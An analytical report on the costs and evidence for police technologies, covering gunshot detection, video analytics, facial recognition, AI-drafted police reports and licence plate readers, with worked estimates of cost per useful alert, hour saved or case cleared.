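Neither city's figures measure accuracy directly, because someone may fire a gun and drive away before police arrive, leaving no witness or cartridge case. The Chicago investigators said they were studying operational value, not technological accuracy. SoundThinking uses this point in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, which stresses that the office had asked for better data. The company has long advertised a 97% accuracy rate, and Edgeworth Economics (2022), a consultancy it hired, reviewed that claim and argued that a missing police report does not show that an alert was wrong. That is true, but the 97% relies on police customers to report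 the company's mistakes, and an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether the alert was wrong.

According to New York's own figures, the share of gunshot alerts that were correct in June 2023 was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was a real gunshot.

### The cost per true alert

Dividing the licence and checking costs in the yearly account by the number of true alerts, which is alerts × precision, gives:

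cost per true alert = (licence ÷ alerts + hours per alert × hourly cost) ÷ precision

New York's three-year renewal cost $22 million, or about $611,000 a month, which comes to $650 for each of June's 940 alerts. Officers spent about 31 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, so two officers at an assumed $60 an hour each added $63, bringing the total to about $713 per alert. The cost per true alert was about $5,500 if 13% of alerts were true and $750 if 95% were.

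Chicago's contract cost $33 million over three years, or about $311 per alert. An average of 3.35 officers spent about 20 minutes on each alert, adding $67 in staff time at the same hourly rate.

| City | Licence per alert | Staff cost per alert | Share with evidence | Cost per alert with evidence | Cost if 95% were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | $650 | $63 | 13% | $5,500 | $750 |
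| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | $311 | $67 | 9% | $4,200 | $400 |

At ordinary wages, checking alerts costs much less than the subscription. That would change if officers had more urgent work to do, as they often did in Chicago.

A confirmed alert may also give police no new information. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 also prompted a call to 911, the US emergency number. Dividing the month's total cost by the other 33 gives about $20,000 for each confirmed shooting that police would otherwise not have heard about. This figure is probably too high, because a 911 call reporting a shooting was enough to confirm an alert, so shootings without a call were harder to confirm.

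### Gunfire that nobody reports

SoundThinking's main reply to its critics is that most gunfire never leads to a 911 call. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, cites a figure of 12% for the share that does. The figure comes from *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, in which Carr and Doleac (2016) compared ShotSpotter records with 911 calls in Washington and Oakland.

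That comparison uses the gunfire ShotSpotter recorded as its total. If the sensors record 1,000 incidents and residents phone in 120, the reporting rate is 12%. If only half of the 1,000 were gunshots, the rate is 24%. The 12% figure therefore cannot show that unconfirmed alerts are real, because it already counts them as gunfire.

The same problem appears in New York. Callers reported 73% of the confirmed shootings in June 2023, which fits the critics' view of the system. But if every unconfirmed alert was also a real shooting that nobody phoned in, callers reported only 10% of all shootings, which fits the company's view.

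An independent check would need known gunshots and known fireworks, or a second way of recording them. The closest thing to one is a large, federally funded evaluation of ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago, led by the criminologist Eric Piza, who describes it in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. In Kansas City, officers were more than 15% more likely to classify reports of gunfire as unfounded in the area with sensors. Piza suggests that the system may sometimes mistake other loud noises for gunfire. But officers also recovered more ballistic evidence and more guns there, so some of the extra visits were useful.

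Piza's team found that this evidence did not raise the share of gun crimes solved in either city, and that shootings with confirmed victims did not fall. Dennis Mares and Andrew Buettner found a more favourable result in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, with 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides in the area with sensors. They estimated savings to society of $5–8 million a year, against a cost of $230,000–350,000. Gunshot detection would easily pay for itself if that result held elsewhere, but it comes from a single coverage area, and Piza's team did not find the same benefit in a much larger evaluation.

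### Slower responses to other emergencies

In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024), Topper and Ferrazares measured how sending officers to alerts affected Chicago's most urgent 911 calls, which include fights in progress and medical emergencies. The Journal of Human Resources published a later version of the paper in July 2026.

Chicago installed sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Two economists compared the change in response times after a district got sensors with the change over the same period in districts that got them later or never. With sensors, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an officer for an urgent call (23%), and officers arrived nearly two minutes later (13%). The chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9%.

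Much of their evidence points to a shortage of officers as the cause:

- On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, arrival times rose by 17%. On better-staffed days they rose by 8%.
- Between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were few alerts, the effect on arrival times was close to zero.
- Each extra alert in a district on a given day went with an arrival delay of about eight seconds for the average urgent call.
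- The fall in arrests came from calls that did not involve guns.

The 104-second delay is surprisingly large for the officer time involved. Alerts took up about 75 officer hours a day across the city. Going by the paper's average for a district, the 12 districts had about 15,300 officer hours a day in total, so alerts used roughly half of 1%. That could still cause delays if few officers are free to answer calls and the alerts come in bursts at night. But at eight seconds per alert, the average of six alerts per district per day accounts for only about 47 seconds of the delay.

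Other changes in those districts may explain part of the rest. Chicago introduced body cameras and new data centres for its police districts at around the same time, but the results barely changed when Topper and Ferrazares adjusted for both. A bigger weakness is that about 45% of calls had no recorded arrival time, but dispatch times were complete and also got longer.

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024, which allowed a rough test of the effect of removing them. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares response times for urgent calls, excluding gunshot calls, before and after the switch-off. It reports that responses became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* and SoundThinking both object that this compares spring and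 summer with autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls.

The criticism of the 4.2-minute figure is fair, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference, about a minute and a quarter, is close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived. However, the two sets of areas differ in many other ways, and the project's leader, Robert Vargas, told city council members that he had not set out to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

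A department with plenty of officers might see no delay. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to cancel out the delay, though they take no position for or against the technology.

### Whether faster arrival saves lives

Police usually reach gunfire sooner with an alert than with a call. New York's auditors found that officers arrived 98 seconds sooner after receiving an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police department replied that this leaves out the time people take to call. In Kansas City, alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the first call. If callers in New York are equally slow, the total advantage in New York is a little over three minutes.

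Other studies that SoundThinking cites mostly find smaller gains. Median response times in Durham, North Carolina, improved by 1.2 minutes more in the pilot area than in the rest of the city. In Camden, New Jersey, police took 3.7 minutes to reach shooting victims with an alert and 5.4 minutes without one. Results from Milwaukee were mixed.

The company also presents shorter investigations as a benefit, citing under 11 minutes per alert in Winston-Salem compared with about 30 for a resident's report. In Chicago, investigations took 20 minutes for alerts, compared with 65 for gun-related 911 calls before the sensors were installed. But an investigation may be short because officers found nothing. About 2.2% of Chicago's alerts led to an arrest, compared with 3.5% of those earlier calls.

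The most important claim, about deaths, comes from *Researchers* (2024), a University of Chicago Crime Lab opinion article for the Chicago Tribune. The article compares shootings close to the borders between police districts with and without sensors. Neighbourhoods on either side of a border tend to be alike, so a difference in survival could be due to the sensors. After the sensors went live, the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the side that had them, compared with an overall share of 17%.

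The sensor districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, and 4% of that is about 85 lives a year. The researchers estimate a roughly three-in-four chance that the technology saves that many. A Chicago Tribune editorial, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), treats the question as settled, despite the roughly one-in-four chance that it does not.

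Other evidence is less encouraging. If a quarter of those who would have died had survived, fatal shootings in Chicago should have fallen noticeably, but Piza's team found no such fall. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun-crime victims, although that count would not show whether more of them survived. In Camden, faster transport to hospital did not reduce deaths.

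The number of lives saved matters more than any other number in this account. At $11 million a year, saving 85 lives a year would cost about $130,000 each. If the true figure were only a tenth of that, each life saved would still cost about $1.3 million, well below what American agencies normally consider worth paying for a safety measure. But delays can kill people too. Topper and Ferrazares found that police reached calls for emergency medical help 69 seconds later after a district got sensors, and Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to wait for police if a scene may be dangerous. Nobody has yet measured both effects together.

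### Cameras that look for bags, crowds and weapons

France tested video analysis before, during and after the 2024 Olympics. Software checked footage from existing cameras for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, crowd surges, fires and people entering closed areas. The law did not allow it to recognise faces. An operator looked at each alert and decided whether to send anyone.

The software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at finding abandoned bags. An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux reported that, at the national railway SNCF, 62% of 270 abandoned-object alerts were false and only 21 were worth acting on. The remaining 80 or so correctly spotted an object that nobody needed to deal with, so although 38% of the alerts were correct, only about 8% were useful to the railway.

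Checking one of these alerts takes far less time than checking a gunshot alert, because the operator only has to look at a screen. If a check takes a minute at $60 an hour, the staff cost is $1 per alert, or about $13 per useful alert. Low precision is much easier to tolerate at that cost, at least until operators start ignoring the alerts.

Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, writes that neither the committee nor members of parliament thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games. Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the trial in *Rapport d'information*. According to the Senate summary, all the users, including the Paris police and SNCF, liked the software, but the results were too limited to justify either keeping it or dropping it.

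Parliament kept the trial going anyway. In April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck out its first attempt at an extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group. A later law on the 2030 Winter Games moved the end date to 31 December 2027. The government has since proposed, in an amendment before the Assemblée nationale, extending the trial to the end of 2030. Green members led by Amirshahi and Arrighi wanted to keep the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software works.

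Weapons are much rarer than abandoned bags, which makes precision harder to achieve. In the summer of 2024, New York police tried walk-through scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns. Even if the scanners flagged every knife, only 12 of 130 alerts, or about 9%, were right. The checks were probably quick. More staff time went to stationing officers beside the machines, which together scanned an average of about 92 people a day in a system that carries millions.

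A false weapon alert can also be dangerous. In October 2025, Omnilert software monitoring security cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a possible gun. The school system's security staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert. But the principal had not seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy before they found out what he had been holding.

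The human check worked in this case, but its result did not reach everyone who had received the alert. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended by sending a possible threat to people for review. A school that buys such a system also needs a reliable way to call off a response, and staff who know how to use it.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition shows that a system can scan huge numbers of people without producing many false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on its use in London gives these figures for the year to September 2025:

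| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

Only about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, but false alerts were much rarer, at one in 310,000, so 99.5% of alerts were correct. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is concerning, although ten cases are too few to measure a racial difference reliably.

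When South Wales Police used an older version of the technology at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were wrong, a precision of 7%. Better algorithms have helped since then. Police can also require a closer match before the system sends an alert, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. London's figures do not show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows which people on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

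There are so few false alerts that checking them takes almost no staff time. The time goes into having enough people on the street to act on the correct ones. A deployment needs staff to run the system, officers nearby to stop people and talk to them, and others to take those they arrest into custody. All of them are on duty whether or not a wanted person comes by.

Police in London made about 200 deployments in the year, with an average of nearly five arrests each. If each deployment occupied 20 officers and staff for six hours at £40 an hour (all assumed figures), staff time would cost £4,800 per deployment, or about £1,000 per arrest. That excludes the van, the software and the time spent processing suspects. With ten people, staff time would cost about £500 per arrest.

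Either figure could be justified for a dangerous suspect police had failed to find for months, but would be hard to justify for somebody two officers could have arrested at home. More than half of the alerts did not end in an arrest, sometimes because the watchlist included people police only wanted to check, such as offenders living under court restrictions. To judge whether the deployments are worthwhile, the force would need to record how long it had been looking for each person and what it had already tried.

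## AI review of recorded video and AI-drafted reports

Police can check recorded material when they have time, which makes it easier to handle than a live alert. But fully checking a summary of an hour-long recording means playing back the whole hour. The time that software saves therefore depends on how much staff still have to watch or listen to.

### Searching recorded video

After a robbery, a detective may have footage from dozens of cameras. Video search software scans it all once to build an index. One model finds people and vehicles, and others label them by features such as a red jacket, a rucksack or a white van. The software stores each label with the camera and time, so the detective can search for red jackets between 6 and 8 p.m. without playing the footage. Some products also accept a typed description. They use a model trained on captioned pictures to turn the description and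 each image into strings of numbers, then rank clips by how close their numbers are to the description's.

A reviewer can check in seconds whether a flagged clip shows the right jacket, but finding what the software missed takes much longer because somebody has to watch footage it did not flag.

In June 2026, the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales. Its announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case in which police used AI to review 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. The announcement doesn't break down the three hours, so they may not include the time officers spent checking the results, and one successful case can't show how often such searches fail.

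Software usually saves less than the 797 hours in the example, because watching all 800 hours of video would cost £32,000 at £40 an hour, and in most cases detectives would watch only the cameras near the scene at around the right time. If they would have watched 60 hours, the software saves at most 57. Anything it finds in the other 740 hours is extra evidence, not saved time. Having somebody watch a random 5% of the 800 hours to look for missed sightings takes another 40 hours, which uses up most of the saving. Skipping this check may be reasonable when the search has already found the suspect, but it is riskier when police want to treat an empty result as evidence that somebody was not there.

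### Scoring body-camera audio

Most American police departments review less than 1% of their body-camera footage, according to Content Engine LLC's *Body Camera Analytics Shows Major Improvement in Police Professionalism* (2024), a press release promoting the analysis software Truleo. Truleo processes all of the footage. It transcribes the audio and searches for language such as insults, threats and profanity, as well as polite or professional speech. It rates officers' conduct and picks out encounters for supervisors to review. Supervisors can also send an officer a clip with a compliment, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

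Software that flags recorded video for review usually gives supervisors more to do. Suppose a department's officers record 150 hours a day and supervisors watch 1% of it, or an hour and a half. If the software flags one five-minute clip for every five hours recorded, supervisors have 30 clips to watch, which takes two and a half hours. That is an hour more than before, but they see the encounters most likely to matter. The roughly 147 hours left unwatched don't count as time saved, because nobody was going to watch them.

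The benefit must therefore come from better policing, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, published in Criminology in May 2026, covers two large agencies, which NHPR names as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. It reports a significant fall in substandard conduct at the agency under a court-supervised reform agreement, and an increase in highly professional encounters at the other. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* gives a larger-sounding figure from an earlier summary, a 57% drop in profanity, insults, threats and similar language among 220 Aurora officers over six months. By the time that article appeared, Aurora had let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse.

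A six-month trial in Arizona had weaker results. It was planned for three agencies, according to Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, but *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports on two, the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police. Officers with Truleo received more "high professionalism" ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but that result weakened once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

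The use-of-force result matters more than the ratings because Truleo produces the ratings. An officer who knows that software is listening may learn to avoid certain words without treating people any better. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI scores with the judgements of trained observers who had coded the same kind of encounters from video. Each of the five AI measures correlated with at least one of the observers' measures, but several things the observers recorded had no counterpart in the AI scores. Both methods led to the same conclusion about the experiment in the footage, so the scores are useful despite these gaps.

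One department in the NHPR report pays $36,000 a year for Truleo. At $60 an hour, the same money would pay for 600 hours of human review, or more than an hour and a half a day. The trials compared officers who had the software with officers who did not, so they cannot show whether spending the money on human reviewers would have improved behaviour as much. That comparison would be especially useful for a small department, where 600 hours could cover a sizeable share of the footage.

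### How a language model drafts a report

Axon, the world's largest maker of body cameras, sells a report-writing product called Draft One. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The officer enters the type and severity of the crime and whether there was an arrest. Speech recognition turns the camera's audio into a transcript. The product then sends the transcript and the officer's entries to a language model, along with Axon's instructions for writing a police report. The model produces a narrative, and the officer edits it and confirms that it is accurate. Axon says the draft can include gaps that the officer must fill and deliberate errors that the officer must find, both meant to stop officers from approving it unread.

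Mistakes can enter an AI-drafted report at any stage, as the data scientist Anthony Berghammer explains in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the US Justice Department. If the speech recognition gets a name wrong, the language model may put the wrong name into an otherwise well-written sentence. The audio also doesn't capture a bruise, a gesture or the position of a knife unless somebody mentions it.

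The calculation for each report is:

minutes saved = minutes to write it unaided − (minutes to edit the draft + minutes to check it)

The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who used Draft One after he and his dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, which is less time than he would have needed to check the draft by playing back the whole search. An officer is likely to check the draft mainly from memory instead. This is much faster and may work well straight after an incident, but it won't catch anything the officer has forgotten or misheard.

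### The trials in Manchester and Anchorage

Axon's advertising quotes police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the criminologist Ian Adams distrusted the figure because it came from officers' own estimates. Axon also told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. That is much less than 82% of the time a typical report takes.

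Adams and colleagues tested Draft One with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. In May 2024, they randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video. For each of 755 reports, the researchers measured the time between opening it in the records system and submitting it. They registered their analysis plan in advance. One of the researchers, Matthew Barter, was a Manchester police lieutenant.

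They found no statistically significant saving. The ranges below come from the trial's published standard errors:

| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Longest 5% left out | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

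The planned analysis, in the first row, is not very informative because report times varied far more than expected. Their standard deviation was more than 500 minutes, compared with the expected 47, probably because officers left some reports open for hours or days. The other rows are more precise but leave out long reports, so they could miss a benefit if the software mainly helps with those. Another analysis kept all 755 reports and used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme times. It estimated a 2% saving, with a range from a 20% saving to a 20% increase in time. A comparison using a full year of data also found no significant change.

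Together, these results are consistent with saving a few minutes per report, but they are very hard to reconcile with 82% or with Axon's 22 minutes.

Even by the vendor's figures, AI drafting would save only a modest amount of time in Manchester. The year of data contained 6,084 reports, about 72 per officer in the trial. Saving 22 minutes on each report would free 26 hours per officer a year, worth about $1,600 at $60 an hour. Saving five minutes would free six hours, worth $360. The department would have to compare these savings with the annual licence cost per officer.

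Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons why Draft One did not save time. Many officers already use standard wording for common offences, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers still had to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property themselves. According to Techdirt, they also spent time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding facts the software had missed. Techdirt quotes Barter as saying it was "just easier to type the report themselves".

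Yet about half of the officers who used Draft One believed it saved them time. Barter told Proof News that officers had less thinking to do, which can feel like saving time. Making the job less tiring may help a department that struggles to keep its staff, but it doesn't give officers more hours on patrol. Adams told Just Science that chiefs should not be surprised if staff love the tool and say it saves time while the records show no change.

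Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months in 2024 and decided not to keep it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*, republished from EFF, reports that the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced any time savings. The deputy chief said officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. This is weaker evidence than the Manchester study because it was the department's own assessment, not a randomised trial, and Proof News gives no sample size or average time. The explanation for the result is much the same in both cases.

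### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Manchester's version of Draft One used GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. Better models should make fewer mistakes and need less editing, so the trial may underestimate what current products can do. However, even a better model can't describe an injury that nobody mentioned on the recording, and later evidence has not yet shown the promised time savings.

A British tool called ADA did worse than Draft One. Hertfordshire police used it in video calls with victims of domestic abuse. It drafted a witness statement from the audio in two or three minutes, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* that using it added an average of 18.5 minutes of work per incident.

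The increase was much larger than that average for the most important cases, those that led to an investigation. The call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer, a total of 54 minutes. For calls that did not involve a crime, the total was 14 minutes. The average was around 18.5 minutes because only about 11% of calls needed a statement.

The evaluation was not a randomised trial, and the researchers relied on summary data from the force, so they could not run some of the statistical tests they wanted. Officers were still learning to use the first version of ADA while helping to develop it, and the researchers expected the second to do better. They also thought some of the extra time on calls might reflect more careful interviewing, which could be a benefit.

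The drafts contained errors that would be easy to miss. The software invented clear weather, a description of a suspect and the time of a threat. In one case, the officer wrote that a man had knocked a phone out of the victim's hand, but in the AI version he had taken it and ended the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird judged that a careful officer might rewrite half of that draft. Officers with dyslexia found ADA more helpful, so offering it only to those who struggle with writing might work better than giving it to everyone. Some other officers said it let them pay more attention to the victim.

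The ACLU describes a more recent American study in which 92 police supervisors rated the quality of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors had an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, and they could not tell which were AI-assisted. Their overall quality ratings showed no reliable difference between the two groups, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (P = 0.038). The estimated effect would move an average report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

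The accuracy result is worrying but not conclusive. The study used only 20 AI-assisted reports, and supervisors rated several qualities besides accuracy, which makes one p-value below 0.05 more likely to arise by chance. The supervisors also weren't at the incidents, so they could only judge how accurate the reports seemed. Still, they were just as likely to send back an AI-assisted report as an ordinary one, which counts against the hope that better drafts would save them time.

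Adams concludes in the ACLU article that no independent evaluation supports vendors' claims to police. The closest favourable evidence he cites comes from medicine, where Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) found that AI note-taking saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. A similar saving seems plausible for police if newer software also fills in the forms, but departments should measure it with timestamps before relying on it.

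### What errors add in court

A department can lose any time it saves with AI-drafted reports if prosecutors won't accept them. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, told Just Science that prosecutors in some places refuse cases that use such reports, while others want police to disclose the use of AI from the start. Police departments often buy the technology without consulting prosecutors. Asking the local prosecutor first takes little effort and could save officers from writing the same report twice.

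Disclosure rules also add work. California's SB 524 requires a label on every page of an AI-generated police report, according to *The Paperwork Revolution*, a blog post by Fluent Nonsense. The label gives defence lawyers a reason to ask which words came from the officer, and a department can answer only if it has kept the original draft and a record of the changes. In England, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected each case that went to court to involve at least three extra documents, which an officer would have to list for prosecutors, redact and supply on request.

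Officers may also remember less about an incident after editing an AI draft than after writing the report themselves, and a trial can come a year or more later. Adams recommends that officers first make notes or dictate their own account, then let the software tidy it up, and then edit every sentence. This should help their memory and give them something to compare with the draft, but it removes much of the time saving that vendors advertise.

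Errors do not have to be very expensive to cancel out the gains. Suppose each report did save the 22 minutes Axon claims, worth $22. If a serious error took up 40 hours of police and prosecution time, worth $2,400, one such error in every 110 reports would wipe out the saving. The 40 hours is an invented figure, and a wrongful conviction would cost far more.

In June 2026, police leaders told forces in England and Wales to stop using AI for court statements and some other criminal justice work. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The halt did not cover all police use of AI. Alex Murray, who leads PoliceAI, said forces needed to slow down and make sure systems were properly assessed first.

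Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) describes two cases that show why. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans, and it produced an account of disorder at a match that never took place. In Derbyshire, a suspended detective is under criminal investigation over allegations of using a chatbot to prepare case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, though the detective had not been charged by late August. Police did not check the software's output in the football case, but the Derbyshire allegation is of deliberate misuse, which a more accurate model would not prevent.

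### Where the 3,000 officers come from

Two days after news of the halt, the government launched PoliceAI, promising to free up 6 million hours of police time, which it equates to 3,000 full-time officers. The centre's first priorities include preparing case files, disclosure and CCTV analysis, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Neighbourhood Policing* dates the saving of 6 million hours a year to 2028–29, though the January 2026 white paper on police reform seemed to promise it soon after the centre opened.

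A footnote in the UK government's white paper explains the calculation. Officials estimated how many hours earlier police AI projects had saved on average per pound spent, then multiplied that by the planned spending. Most of those projects involved redacting files or sorting through them. The footnote calls the result "a rough approximation of magnitude" and does not mention any deduction for checking. Some of the original projects may have measured savings after checking, but readers can't tell from the published explanation.

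A second problem with applying the average to new tasks is that some AI output takes longer to check. Redaction software blurs faces or removes names, and an officer can check the result by looking at it. To check a case summary properly, the officer has to go back to the original evidence, because the summary may have left out a fact. A pound spent on case summaries may therefore save fewer hours than a pound spent on redaction.

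The white paper estimates that the software could save up to 60% of the time officers spend redacting audio and video, or 11,000 officer days a month. Officials compared current practice in several forces with the same work done using better software and a more efficient process, so some of the saving may come from the process, which a force could adopt without buying the software. Jones, in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, says redaction could free over a million hours a year once all 43 forces use the technology, and that the government had supported 26 so far. That would be about a sixth of the 6 million hours.

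The project team building a case-file tool described in *AI assistants in policing* thinks the tool could halve preparation time "with further development". The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, which was due to finish in March 2026, is meant to measure productivity directly and would be a better basis for an estimate than the team's own projection.

The conversion from hours to officers is reasonable. It assumes 2,000 hours per officer a year, which is more than most people work, so 6 million hours would equal somewhat more than 3,000 officers. But an officer who saves ten minutes on each of several tasks may not gain a useful block of time for patrol. Jones herself warned that AI models "will always hallucinate", so some checking will always be needed.

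The programme could still be worth the money even if the estimate of hours saved is far too high. The government plans to spend £115 million on police AI and automation over three years, or about £38 million a year. If that saved 6 million hours a year, each hour would cost about £6.40. If checking took up three-quarters of those hours, the remaining 1.5 million would equal the work of about 750 officers. Each hour would then cost around £26, still less than the £40 assumed for staff time. These figures leave out what forces spend themselves, which can be substantial. Developing the first version of ADA took Hertfordshire the equivalent of two full-time officers.

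## What face matching and licence plate readers add to investigations

In many crimes, police never identify a suspect. In 2023 they cleared 8.2% of reported US vehicle thefts by arrest, the lowest rate for any offence in the FBI's data, according to City Journal. Detectives like plate readers and retrospective facial recognition mainly because these tools can produce a possible name within minutes from half a number plate or a still from a shop camera.

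### How a plate or a face becomes a lead

Woodburn, a small city in Oregon, used Flock cameras for eight months in 2025. Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), an internal review of every search its officers made, describes how some cases developed. In one, thieves stole credit cards from a car and used them in shops. Walmart video showed part of a plate. An officer searched Flock for the partial plate, found the full number and used the registration to identify a possible male suspect. Police in nearby Salem then found the car in their own plate records, with a woman in the passenger seat. The officer identified her by looking into the man's associates, and police later arrested the man.

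After one licence plate alert, officers recovered a stolen car within 15 minutes. Another alert led them to a man who had driven over his former girlfriend and evaded arrest for six months. A plate search can also reduce the amount of video a detective has to watch. After someone took a phone from a shopping trolley, a search placed the suspect's car near another shop, so the officer knew to ask that shop for its footage.

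Plate searches can clear people too. After a Woodburn resident reported that a trespasser had photographed his house, officers traced the man through his plate and learned that he had a legitimate reason to be there. The police chief of San Marino, California, said in Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) that the cameras had helped his officers drop false leads.

A plate identifies a vehicle, but someone other than the owner may have been driving it, or a thief may have moved the plate to another car. The British College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) warns that identifying a vehicle should not replace other enquiries. In a Woodburn case involving a threat with a gun, the officer used the car's registration to find a photograph of a possible suspect and put it in a photo line-up, and the victim picked him out.

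A face search can return candidates even if the offender isn't in the database, and the top candidate is then just the closest lookalike. The investigator has to compare the images and look for corroboration, such as phone records or a witness who knows the candidate. A photo line-up is much weaker evidence here than in the gun case, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the offender, and a victim may pick him for the same reason.

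### From searches to solved cases in Woodburn

Woodburn's review makes it possible to follow the searches through to their results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches by Woodburn officers | 2,478 |
| Investigations in which they searched | 354 |
| Investigations with a recorded result | 115 |
| Investigations to which the department says Flock contributed | 81 |
| Cases cleared | 26 |
| Cases cleared by arrest | 16 |

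Police normally "clear" a case by arresting and charging someone and handing the case to prosecutors. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* explains that they can also clear a case if they have enough evidence for an arrest but cannot make one, for example because the suspect has died. Woodburn's ten other clearances include stolen cars that officers recovered without arresting anyone.

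The department recorded a contribution from Flock in 81 of 354 investigations, or 23%. It reports 70% because it includes only the 115 investigations with a recorded result, though it presumes that Flock probably did not help in the others. It also counts as contributions six cases in which officers only added a car to a hot list, and alerts where officers could not find the car.

Woodburn's cost can be estimated from prices in other cities. According to Forbes, Lexington, Kentucky, paid $236,000 a year for 100 cameras, or $2,360 each, while Berkeley, California, approved a two-year purchase that works out at about $4,100 per camera per year. Woodburn installed its cameras gradually, and adding up the time each one was available to officers gives about 8.5 years. At $3,000 per camera per year, they would have cost roughly $25,600. If each search took five minutes of staff time at $60 an hour,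 searching would have added $12,400. The total is about $38,000, or roughly $1,500 per cleared case.

The network was still growing for much of that time, but it did not become more efficient in September and October, when 22 or 23 cameras were running. On the same assumptions, those two months cost about $2,100 per cleared case. That figure is based on only seven cases, and some investigations may have succeeded later.

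Some of the 26 cases would have been cleared without the cameras. A buyer therefore needs to know:

cost per additional case solved = (licence + staff time) ÷ (cases cleared with the tool × share that would otherwise have stayed unsolved)

Nobody has measured that last share in Woodburn, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share that would otherwise have stayed unsolved | Additional cases solved | Cost per additional case |
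|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | $1,500 |
| Half | 13 | $2,900 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | $5,900 |
| One in ten | 2.6 | $14,600 |

These figures leave out training and the time officers spent following up leads. Even so, $5,900 would be cheap for solving a rape or an armed robbery, but expensive for a shoplifting case.

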